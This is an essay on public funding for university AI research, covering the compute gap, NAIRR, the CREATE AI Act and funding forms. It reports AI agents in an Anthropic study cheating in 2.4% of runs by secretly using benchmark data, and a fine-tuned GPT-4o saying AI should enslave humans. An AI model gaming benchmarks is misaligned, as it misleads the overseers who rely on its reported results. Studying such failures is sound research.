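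The Defense Department was one of the biggest funders of American university research until 1970, but political pressure cut this funding by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that after the cuts, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had relied on military funding were more likely than others to leave, and many joined companies, where some patented more. Even so, science-based innovation seems to have fallen in the affected technologies.

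Companies hired the scientists but did not replace everything that the public money had produced. This is the best evidence for the fifth premise, because it covers both the research companies did themselves and the research they paid universities to do. But companies in the 1970s had far less money than frontier labs now spend on research, so AI companies would probably make up for more of a similar cut today.

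### What university research does to company research

If universities do more research, companies could do less of their own, or they could do more, an effect economists call crowding in. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examines this in American listed companies between 1980 and 2015.

A promising technology attracts university and company researchers at the same time, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study instead used changes in agency budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the congressional subcommittees responsible for those budgets. The changes affected each company differently, depending on which agencies funded the science closest to its own. The table gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a quantity varies.

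| Increase in relevant university output | Company patents | Company papers | Scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| PhD theses | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| University papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

University patents therefore reduced company research, while PhD graduates increased it. The companies' profits also fell when universities patented more, probably because startups used the patents to compete with them. This hurts the established companies but not necessarily anyone else, since customers benefit from a better product whether an old company or a new one makes it. The study also excludes most startups' gains.

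The result for papers fits AI less well, since companies adopted attention and FlashAttention soon after researchers published them. The journal version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, is more cautious, reporting little immediate, direct response to papers overall but a stronger one in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier, a description that fits frontier AI labs. A study of immediate responses would also miss research like Andrew Barto's, which companies ignored for years.

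The finding about graduates is probably the most relevant to AI, because AI companies hire so many of them and a large part of a typical grant pays for students. It suggests that grants to universities would lead companies to do more research overall. But the data stop in 2015, before the transformer was introduced, and Arora and colleagues treat AI as an exception to large companies' general retreat from basic science.

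### The free-market objection

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist who later ran the private University of Buckingham, has argued since the 1990s that governments don't need to fund science. Britain and the United States industrialised with little public money for research. He also thinks economists exaggerate how easily companies copy each other. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues estimated in 1981 that imitating a new product cost about two thirds as much as developing it. A company also needs its own scientists to understand what its rivals have done. On this view, public money mostly displaces private money and gives politicians control over the results.

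The Cato Institute (2020), a free-market think tank, adds that war rather than economics led the two governments to fund research. It says Vannevar Bush argued for peacetime funding in 1945 because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited, and that he borrowed the economic argument from Francis Bacon, who had made it in 1605. This may be a fair account of Bush's motives, but a policy can succeed whatever the reasons for adopting it.

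The historical argument that companies would do this research themselves deserves more attention, and the American laboratories of the interwar years support it. But American industry could also draw on European science, much of it from state-funded German universities, so its success doesn't show what would happen if every government stopped funding research. Copying is also often cheaper in AI than in manufacturing, as with FlashAttention.

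Supporters of public funding reply that it attracts private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) quotes a finding that each dollar of government research money given to companies leads to $1.70 of research in total. It says most other studies find 10 to 30 cents of extra company research for each dollar spent in universities and government laboratories. ITIF also argues that more federal spending is unlikely to crowd out company research now, because it did not when it was more than twice as large a share of the economy.

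The $1.70 figure comes from a study of 17 countries by Guellec and van Pottelsberghe for the OECD, and it is a poor argument for university grants. The study found that civilian research in universities and government laboratories had no effect on what companies spent, while defence research there displaced some of that spending. Arora and colleagues note that other studies conflict too. Finding no effect still helps the case for public funding, because it means that public research adds to private research instead of replacing it.

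Crowding out can also happen through pay, if extra grants draw scientists away from companies. This was a reasonable worry when the government was the largest funder of scientists' work. In AI, companies pay far more than universities, so a few more grants are unlikely to draw many scientists away.

Kealey's complaint about politics is harder to answer. The study of listed companies by Arora and colleagues works only because the membership of congressional subcommittees affects agency budgets, which is not a scientific reason to fund one field over another. Arrow, who wanted more public research, cited a colleague's argument that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much. NSF's decision to hold back money from ordinary grants in 2026 for the administration's priorities is a recent example of centralisation. These are good reasons to protect grant decisions from politicians,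 but companies have their own biases and neglect different kinds of research.

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' history of government support for computing, takes the theoretical objections seriously but concludes that companies would still do too little research on their own. It argues for open, exploratory research mainly because such work guides and complements what companies do, and less because it leads to spin-off products that might compete with theirs. Arora and colleagues' later findings on patents and graduates fit this argument reasonably well.

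For AI, the more serious part of the free-market objection is that public funding may duplicate companies' work. A university team that proposes to make today's language models slightly cheaper to run is probably working on the same problem as several companies, and its main contribution may be to publish the answer. Companies are much less likely to do research that could embarrass them or make their existing investments obsolete. An agency can't observe what companies would have done without its grant, but it can ask applicants to explain why no company is likely to do the work and publish it.

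## Whether universities can still contribute to advanced AI

Research that companies neglect is a good use of public money only if universities can do it. In 1977 the Air Force needed to pay only a postdoctoral researcher and two students to revive reinforcement learning, because almost no one else worked in the field and they could test their ideas on a modest computer. Sceptics say those conditions no longer hold. They argue that companies now improve AI mainly by spending more on chips and engineers than universities could ever afford, so the returns on old grants are a poor guide to what new ones would achieve.

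A sceptic can accept the histories of reinforcement learning and ImageNet and still make this argument. It casts doubt on the fourth premise, that extra research money returns more than it costs, because economists have mostly measured those returns in medicine and other fields where universities could buy the equipment they needed.

### The compute gap

In an April 2024 survey, 50 academics from 35 institutions could typically use four graphics chips (GPUs) for days at a time, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) notes that 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers from cloud companies. The sample was small and came from Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs in the published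 papers it examined.

Four GPUs are enough for some serious work. The 2024 study showed that they could reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion adjustable settings, in 18 days, compared with the three days its developers needed with 64 GPUs. But GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on a similar amount of text, has 175 billion settings. At the same rate, four GPUs would need more than eight years to train it, and GPT-3 is now far behind the leading models.

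The gap is also growing. The computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer, or roughly 4,000-fold over a five-year doctorate. The hardware used for a typical language research paper became only about 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025, judging by the figures in Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. The first figure measures the total computation in a training run and the second measures hardware speed, but academics couldn't close a gap that large by running their machines for longer.

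Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of NSF's entire 2025 AI funding in about nine days. Much of that spending presumably went to running Claude for customers, but no realistic research grant would cover even a small part of the rest.

Universities also differ a lot in how much they spend on computing research. Allen and Taufer report that a computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year, up from $28.5 million the year before, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. In the states that NSF targets for help because they win few grants, the leading research universities spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in other states. Stanford may be able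 to afford experiments that the University of Wyoming, where Allen works, cannot.

### Who builds the leading models

Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost of deep learning was pricing academics out. Universities and companies had previously divided the work between them for decades, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the end of that arrangement to companies' advantages in data, computing power and skilled people.

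More recent figures are similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them and worked with universities on another five, while universities produced one on their own.

Epoch AI's list of notable models is strong evidence that universities no longer build leading systems, but weaker evidence that they no longer contribute useful ideas. Epoch AI chooses models that set records, attract many citations or have historical importance. But university research can improve systems that universities don't build, as aerodynamics research has done for airliners. FlashAttention, for example, isn't a model, so it wouldn't appear on the list however many companies used it.

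Counting papers gives nearly the opposite result. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%, according to Stanford HAI. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, more likely because companies had started to keep more of their best work secret than because university research had recovered.

Academics have mostly adapted to the compute gap by studying models that companies paid to train. In Hao and colleagues' sample of about 6,500 papers on foundation models, academics led 4,851 and company researchers 1,425. Only 13% of the papers were about training a model from scratch. Most of the rest were about adapting a finished model or how it behaves in use. The most popular model was Llama, which Meta lets people download. Among the minority of papers that named a funder, 85% had government money. Public funding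 is useful for this kind of research, but the research depends on companies continuing to release their models.

More computing power seems to help a paper only a little. Chen, Bao and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had at least 84% of the computing power but no more than 32% of the citations. About 15% of the papers in that fifth were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9% of the others. After adjusting for topic and year, papers with ten times as much computing power ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

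That is encouraging for a laboratory with four GPUs. But citations mainly measure influence on other academics, who face the same limits, and frontier labs often don't publish their most expensive experiments. It would be more useful to know whether those companies use what universities produce.

### Recent university work that companies use

University researchers have contributed to advanced AI in several recent cases. For example, a language model assigns attention weights to the earlier words in a text, and these weights must add up to 100% even when none of those words matter. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues showed that models put the spare weight on the first few words. A model soon writes nonsense if software discards those words to save memory, but it can continue for millions of words if the software keeps them along with the most recent ones.

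The open models OpenAI released in August 2025 include a related fix that lets each attention unit attend to nothing. OpenAI credited both the MIT team's work and a similar idea from a programmer's blog, so companies would probably have found a solution without MIT.

Songlin Yang, another MIT doctoral student, worked on avoiding the computation that attention needs to compare words with one another. In 2024 Yang and two Nvidia researchers published Gated DeltaNet, which replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory. For each new word, the model looks up related information in the memory, compares it with the new information and stores the correction, while older material fades. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation, whereas ordinary attention would quadruple it. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba used this method in three quarters of the layers of a new model,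 Qwen3-Next.

Companies also adopt tests that university researchers help create. In May 2025, Stanford researchers and the non-profit Laude Institute released Terminal-Bench, which measures whether AI agents can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reported its new models' scores on it the same month.

Safety research can be cheaper still. In early 2025, a team led by the non-profit Truthful AI, with members at University College London and Warsaw University of Technology, used OpenAI's paid service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. Within months, OpenAI was examining the internals of its own models to find the cause.

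Most of this work relied on companies for staff, models or both, so it isn't evidence of what universities could do alone. The researchers could also test all of it fairly cheaply. Replacements for today's models are harder to test, because many ideas that work in a model with a billion parameters stop helping at a hundred billion, and a university usually can't afford to test them at that size. Gated DeltaNet, for example, needed a company like Alibaba to try it at scale.

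Some people in industry still want universities to look for such replacements. In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year plan for AI and its hardware, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue that companies' focus on large language models can limit the search for new directions "where academia excels". The team includes people from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI as well as professors.

Advocates disagree about how ambitious universities should be. In *Two Gaps America Must Close to Win the AI Race*, Kennedy (2025), a former university president, criticised the US AI Action Plan for neglecting PhD-level talent and the computing power that universities need "to lead". Chesterman and Loy think universities can't compete at the frontier and shouldn't try. They would prefer universities to judge the quality of research, track where data and results came from, and act as a check on companies.

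Given the size of the compute gap, Chesterman and Loy are right about the frontier. The role they propose for universities, checking models, takes much less computing power than building them, but it often requires information that companies withhold. Developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI.

### What falling prices change

Using a model of any given ability is getting much cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science that came largely from researchers at New York University, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost about four hundredths of a cent, according to Roodman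 and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The cost of an experiment with 10,000 such questions would have fallen from $3,000 to $4.

Models that academics can run on their own machines have improved quickly too. The best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Researchers can inspect and modify these models, which companies rarely allow with their leading ones.

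However, the 13-fold figure is for using a finished model, and a frontier training run is still far beyond any university. The figure also applies only to a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen even as the price of a given level of performance fell, presumably because evaluators want to test the newest models, which do more computation per question.

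The effect of a year's delay in access to new models depends on the research. A group studying why models generalise loses little by working on last year's model, but a group studying whether the newest models deceive their users needs access to them sooner.

### When AI does the research

Universities have fallen behind on computing power, but they have kept a large supply of clever people with ideas. AI agents threaten that advantage. If agents can produce and test ideas themselves, a grant that pays for a graduate student may buy less than it used to.

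In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested at Anthropic whether AI agents could reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each fault, they ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel. The agents read a survey of published research, proposed ways of retraining a small open model, and tried them out. Each attempt could use one GPU for about 30 minutes.

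The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result each attempt closed on each benchmark. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, so an attempt had to improve on the original model on every benchmark to score above zero. The winning methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on larger models and on benchmarks that the agents never saw.

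Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be inflated by chance. Even so, the agents' results on hidden benchmarks are hard to dismiss, and the unfairness won't matter to a laboratory that wants a fault fixed.

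The agents also relied on earlier work by people, who had defined the faults and built ways to measure them. University researchers helped create several of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for instance by secretly using benchmark data. As agents do more research, good tests that are hard to cheat on should become more valuable.

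The mathematics results are worse news for universities, because theory was the standard example of research that needs little computing power. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. The proof came out of work with Claude, Understanding AI reported. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Companies answered both questions first, though academics had worked on them for decades. Academics still contributed afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

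Agents make small laboratories more capable, even though they make some academic work less necessary. In the Anthropic study, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, less than paying one researcher for eight hours. The 150 attempts would take about 75 hours of training on a single GPU, so a group with four equally good GPUs could finish the training in a day, although evaluating the results would take longer. A typical academic group could therefore have afforded this study, as long as it could buy access to the model.

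That condition matters because companies often use their best models internally before they sell them. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, according to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). If academics can use only weaker models, they will tend to be second to solve any problem that a company finds interesting.

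Paying academics to look for small improvements on a standard benchmark has become hard to justify, because agents do it for $4 an hour. Researchers who work out how to measure something new, or who can explain why a method works, can now use agents to help them at low cost. Agents may learn to do those things as well. If they do, the case for university research would rest mainly on its independence from companies and on training people who understand AI, and universities might need to spend more of a grant on access to strong models than on salaries.

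### Graduates who leave for companies

Many of the people universities train go to work for AI companies. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. They call this a "flight" that could stunt the training of the next generation.

The share of new PhDs who go to companies has since fallen, to 63% in the United States and Canada in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Between 2022 and 2024, the number who went to companies rose only from 280 to 288, while the number who stayed in academia rose from 79 to 145. Some of the 145 may have taken temporary postdoctoral posts and moved to a company later, but these figures don't suggest a mass departure from academia.

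Even at 71%, most of these moves were a benefit of public funding rather than a failure of it. Arora and colleagues found that companies do more research of their own when universities produce more PhDs in relevant subjects. David Silver's move from Alberta to DeepMind shows how much one graduate can bring to a company. Companies would probably train too few such people themselves, because a company that pays for someone's doctorate can lose them to a rival.

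Universities don't need to keep most of their graduates. A professor who supervises one new PhD every two years for 30 years trains 15 people, and only one of them has to become a professor for the field to stay the same size. If graduates stayed in academia at the 2022 rate, about three of the 15 would do so. According to Stanford HAI, computing departments expect to have 4,721 tenure-track faculty in 2026–27, up from 4,220 two years earlier, although this forecast covers much more than AI.

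Losing professors does more damage than losing graduates, because it also affects the students those professors would have taught. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that students at the affected universities went on to start fewer AI companies. Public money could do more good if spent on making good teachers want to stay than on trying to stop graduates from leaving.

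The country where graduates settle may matter more to taxpayers than whether they join a company. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of the people who earned PhDs in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents, and that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. A graduate who joins a company in California still contributes to the American economy. If visa rules force that graduate to leave, another country gets much of the benefit of a doctorate that American taxpayers helped fund.

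## What forms public investment can take

A professor who is thinking of leaving for a company may want a grant, computing power, a secure salary or all three. Governments pay for each in a different way, and which of these they fund affects who chooses the research topics.

| Form | What it mainly buys | Whom it reaches | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants to investigators | Time for students and researchers to work on a question they chose | Many small groups | Decisions take months, and reviewers favour safe proposals |
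| Research institutes | A team that shares staff and data, often for five years | A few dozen universities and their partners | Members keep the institute going after its subject stops mattering |
| Shared compute | Time on chips, with some technical help | Eligible researchers who already have staff | Chips age quickly, and groups without grants can't use them |
| Fellowships and chairs | A salary or stipend with few conditions | Selected individuals | Committees pick people who are already successful |
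| Large public laboratories | Permanent staff and equipment under one management | Employees and visitors | Managers back the wrong approach, and politicians fight over the site |

NSF's 2027 budget request shows roughly how an agency divides money between these forms across all the sciences. It included $246.5 million for graduate fellowships, $150 million for early-career professors, almost $200 million for research centres and $81 million to continue building one supercomputing facility.

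Researchers usually ask for every form of public investment. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) reports on an NSF workshop whose participants wanted money for institutes, projects, individuals and collaborations with industry. The paper deliberately does not rank particular activities. That is understandable because it covers five disciplines, but an unranked list is of little help to an agency with a fixed budget.

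Some of the better evidence is about funding people instead of projects. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds scientists for years at a time and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists who had NIH grants. The charity's scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also more that were rarely cited. They were already leading researchers, though, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of giving everyone the same freedom.

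### What $1 billion buys

In its 2025 plan, NSF expected its average research grant to be $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in all. At that average, $1 billion would fund about 1,730 grants, which would have raised NSF's success rate that year from 18% to about 23%.

Computing prices change quickly. In 2025, cloud companies such as Lambda charged about $3 an hour for one Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 12,700 chips continuously for three years.

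Most groups need both people and chips, so the more useful comparison is between mixtures:

| Use of $1 billion over three years | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| Grants alone | 1,730 |
| Grants, each with four chips running all the time | 1,120 |
| Grants, each with four chips running a quarter of the time | 1,520 |

Four chips running constantly for three years would cost $315,000, more than half the grant. If each group needs them only a quarter of the time, the cost per group falls to $79,000. This is the best argument for sharing computers, because a research group often needs a lot of computing for a few weeks and then very little while it interprets the results. Sharing also makes larger experiments possible. The training run that would take four chips more than eight years would take 1,000 similar chips about two weeks, if the work divided up perfectly.

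Buying chips can be cheaper than renting them if researchers keep them busy, but a government then owns hardware that loses value quickly. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a five-year-old chip does about a quarter as much as a new one of the same price. Taufer and colleagues warn that a single large purchase could leave researchers with computers that are "plentiful but obsolete". They want continuing funds for replacements, support staff and training.

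### How NAIRR works

The National AI Research Resource connects researchers with computers, models and data that federal agencies and companies provide. It doesn't own most of these resources. When the pilot began in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

During the NAIRR pilot, researchers at American universities, non-profits and similar bodies applied online, usually with a proposal of about three pages that described the question, named the resource they wanted and justified the amount. Reviewers checked that the project suited the programme and that the team was ready to use the resource, and NAIRR then matched the project with a provider. Successful teams typically received computing time or credits for up to a year, but no money for salaries. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes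 a monthly allocation cycle, which is much faster than an ordinary grant competition.

NSF says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years. Those are respectable numbers for a programme that relied heavily on donations, but they measure use rather than discoveries. NSF could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly received computing time with those who narrowly missed out, as Azoulay and colleagues did with NIH grants. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

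Government Executive (2026) reported that the NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On September 1, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single website for applicants, train users and coordinate the providers. NSF had asked for a lean organisation, as the AI Action Plan recommended.

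The new centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is lean compared with what a federal task force proposed in 2023. The task force estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and other resources, with new purchases every two years to keep them current. It allowed $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation that would run NAIRR. The new centre will get $7 million a year, and the award does not include a national stock of new chips. NAIRR is also not guaranteed to be permanent, since the agreement lasts five years and no law yet requires the National Science Foundation to continue it.

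### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act, which has two versions in Congress, would put NAIRR into law. Supporters first introduced it in 2023, but it stalled in a Senate committee. The House Science Committee approved the current House version 29 to 0 in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, argued that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

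The Senate version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR and set up an office to run it. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits could apply for access, as could people at government laboratories and small companies with federal funding. The office could charge fees but would have to offer some free access. The bill covers research on AI and research that uses it, without reserving a share for either.

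The Senate version of the CREATE AI Act doesn't authorise any money. Under the House version, funding would come from donations by agencies and companies instead of new appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*. The House committee did back a bill that day authorising $20 million a year for another body, the federal centre that tests AI systems. Passing the CREATE AI Act would still be worth something because NSF could no longer legally close NAIRR, though it could comply by running a very small one.

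In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the committee vote as the House bill's last action. Both bills lapse if Congress passes neither before its current term ends at the turn of the year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte has also put NAIRR into a draft package that would override many state AI laws. Being part of a larger bill could help NAIRR pass, but opposition to the controversial override could also cause the popular programme to fail.

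### Regional hubs

NSF announced a second computing programme on July 31, 2026. It plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, with typical awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years. The terms are in *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). Universities and non-profits form a regional group, ideally with companies, charities and state governments. NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training, but the group has to find all the money for computers, data and software. The first applications were due on November 4.

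An average hub would get about $2 million a year, enough for perhaps ten technical staff. Many universities lack such staff, and donors seldom want to pay for them. But these staff will mainly help scientists use AI, so researchers who study AI itself may gain less.

A small federal award for the hubs may persuade states and donors to contribute. New York has already shown that a state can help fund university computing through Empire AI, a consortium that began with more than $400 million in public and private money. The prospect of attracting such contributions is a better argument for the hubs than the one Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made in NSF's announcement. He said the hubs would provide computing on a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone, but a federal programme could do it if Congress paid for one.

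Poorer states will find it harder to raise such sums, so the programme could widen the gaps between universities that it is meant to narrow. NSF lets states apply together and offers planning grants, which should help a little. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell say they intend to support participants. All four sell computing hardware, so regional groups should check whether a donation commits them to buying more from the donor later.

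Klosowski (2026) points out in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that a university lending its computers to others still pays for the electricity and staff, and will lose interest in sharing if it gets nothing back. Klosowski wants written agreements that set out what each partner receives, such as computing time, the finished model or part of the research funding.

### Larger proposals and what became of them

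The most ambitious American proposal came from the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 set a target of $32 billion a year for civilian research by 2026. Congress never came close to meeting it. The commission also proposed an independent technology agency, and Congress adopted a weaker version by creating the Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) directorate inside the National Science Foundation.

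The $32 billion would have paid for about 55,000 average NSF grants in a single year, far more than the 32,200 research proposals NSF expected across all fields in 2025. The commission also wanted to fund many other things, such as computing and laboratories, but the comparison shows how hard it would have been to spend the money well that quickly.

In their 2025 paper for the Computing Research Association, Taufer and colleagues asked the government to "fully" fund NAIRR and FASST, an Energy Department plan for AI in science and security, but did not propose a total. The task force's figure for NAIRR works out to about $430 million a year, and a 2024 Senate bill that never passed would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for FASST. If those are the right figures, the request comes to about $2.8 billion a year, nearly as much as civilian agencies were reporting for all AI research and development.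 Most of it would go to computing and the Energy Department's laboratories, which is odd because the rest of the paper argues mainly for exploratory research on new kinds of AI. The Genesis Mission has since taken over much of FASST's purpose.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2024 that a "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for computing. RAISE, the European Commission's more modest alternative, began with a pilot worth €107 million.

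CERN is an imperfect model. No company wants to build a particle collider, and physicists have used CERN's largest one since 2008. An AI laboratory would compete with companies for both staff and chips, and its first computers would be out of date within about five years. The proposal makes more sense if its main aim is a capable laboratory that companies don't control, which could build open models and test commercial ones. But a government could test models for far less than €30 billion.

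### The case against buying computers first

Kennedy proposes a National Academic Compute Fund but doesn't name a sum. Kennedy argues against leaving academic computing to companies because they can end a partnership when the market changes, steer research towards their own interests, and restrict what researchers disclose. All three concerns apply to NAIRR's donated resources.

Critics of compute-first spending worry that public money would make that dependence worse. In 2021 two research groups, AI Now and Data & Society, argued that NAIRR would probably rent from the largest cloud companies and so strengthen the firms it was supposed to counterbalance. A government can avoid some of this by owning computers, though it will probably still buy the chips from Nvidia. Another risk is that researchers with free access to large computers choose projects that need them. Chen and colleagues note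 in their ten-year plan for AI hardware that AI methods change within months while hardware takes years, so a machine designed for today's models may be poorly suited to later ones.

The evidence on citations also favours the critics, since papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked only slightly higher. A group with a grant but little computing can still do theory, design tests or study small models. Without a grant, it may have nobody to do the work, even if it has computing. Computing should come first only where researchers already have salaries and ideas but lack the computing to test them, which is true of some groups working on replacements for today's models.

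### The case against slow peer review

NSF aims to decide on most proposals within six months, and a new generation of AI models may appear while the applicant waits. Preparing proposals also takes research time. Herbert and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Australian scientists had spent the equivalent of 550 working years on one annual round of medical research applications, about four fifths of which failed.

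In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that, even among funded projects, better review scores were associated with more citations and patents. That is a reason to keep expert review, but a $50,000 award for a quick experiment needs less of it than a five-year institute, because a poor choice wastes less money.

In its 2027 budget request, NSF proposed offering fast grants alongside longer ones and testing "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Golden tickets might have helped someone like Harry Klopf, whose theory of the brain led to reinforcement learning. Neither reform would have prevented the delays of 2026, since reviewers didn't cause most of them.

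### Many small grants or a few large bets

A team in NSF's X-Labs programme that received $30 million a year for three years would cost as much as 156 average grants. The team would need to be extremely good to justify that cost, but some projects can't be split up, such as building a large dataset or training an open model that thousands of others will use.

In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that small teams more often took a field in a new direction, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. This is a correlation, and people may form large teams for work that needs them. Still, the finding fits the history of reinforcement learning fairly well.

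Companies already invest heavily in the leading approach to AI, so a government adds more by funding many small groups with different ideas. The same reasoning supports funding exploratory research over work on national priorities. An advantage of a priority such as using AI to find new materials is that officials can tell whether it is succeeding. But officials have to know which subjects matter to set priorities, and in 1977 few would have chosen reinforcement learning. An agency could reserve a fixed share of its AI funding, perhaps half, for questions that researchers choose themselves.

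National laboratories suit work that needs secure data, permanent engineers or very large machines. They train fewer students than universities, and the studies of listed companies suggest that graduates are one of the most valuable things companies get from public research. Governments can use the strengths of both by paying a laboratory to run the computers and universities to do most of the research, as NAIRR partly does.

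### What to ask of companies

Governments could make AI companies pay for some of this research. A 1% levy on computing costs would raise about $400 million a year from Anthropic alone at its recent rate of spending, enough for nearly 700 grants. Other industries already pay levies for research. Australian farmers pay them on what they produce, and the government matches much of the money. British gambling companies have paid a compulsory levy since April 2025, and a fifth of it goes to research. Ministers made it compulsory partly because voluntary donations left doubts about the research's independence.

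The gambling levy is the closer precedent for research on the harms of AI, which companies have little reason to fund. A levy is a weaker way to pay for general AI research. Much of the benefit goes to users and other industries, so ordinary taxes spread the cost more fairly. Companies would also pass some of the levy on to customers or move spending abroad, and a finance ministry might cut its own contribution in response.

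Matching funding is easier to introduce. NSF reports that its first $135 million for nine regional technology programmes attracted more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments. That is about $11 for every public dollar, but commitments aren't always paid, and some sponsors would have spent the money anyway. Matching also favours research that sponsors already want, so it is poorly suited to work on bias or on alternatives to a company's main product.

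Giving researchers access to their models would cost companies much less than a levy. Safety researchers need to study the newest systems, and a grant cannot get them access if a company refuses it. When access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it from researchers who publish embarrassing results. European law already requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI models, with protection for trade secrets and security.

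### Questions for judging a strategy

A reader who finds a research section in a national AI strategy can test it with five questions:

1. How much of the money pays for research? Subtract computing, buildings, training and help for companies. In the United States, dividing the rest by $577,000 gives a rough number of grants.
2. Is it new? Compare the funding agency's total budget before and after the announcement. If the total hasn't grown, find out which field lost money.
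3. How many years does it cover? A doctorate often takes five or six years in America, so a two-year programme can't pay for one. A computing programme should also say who will pay for the next set of chips.
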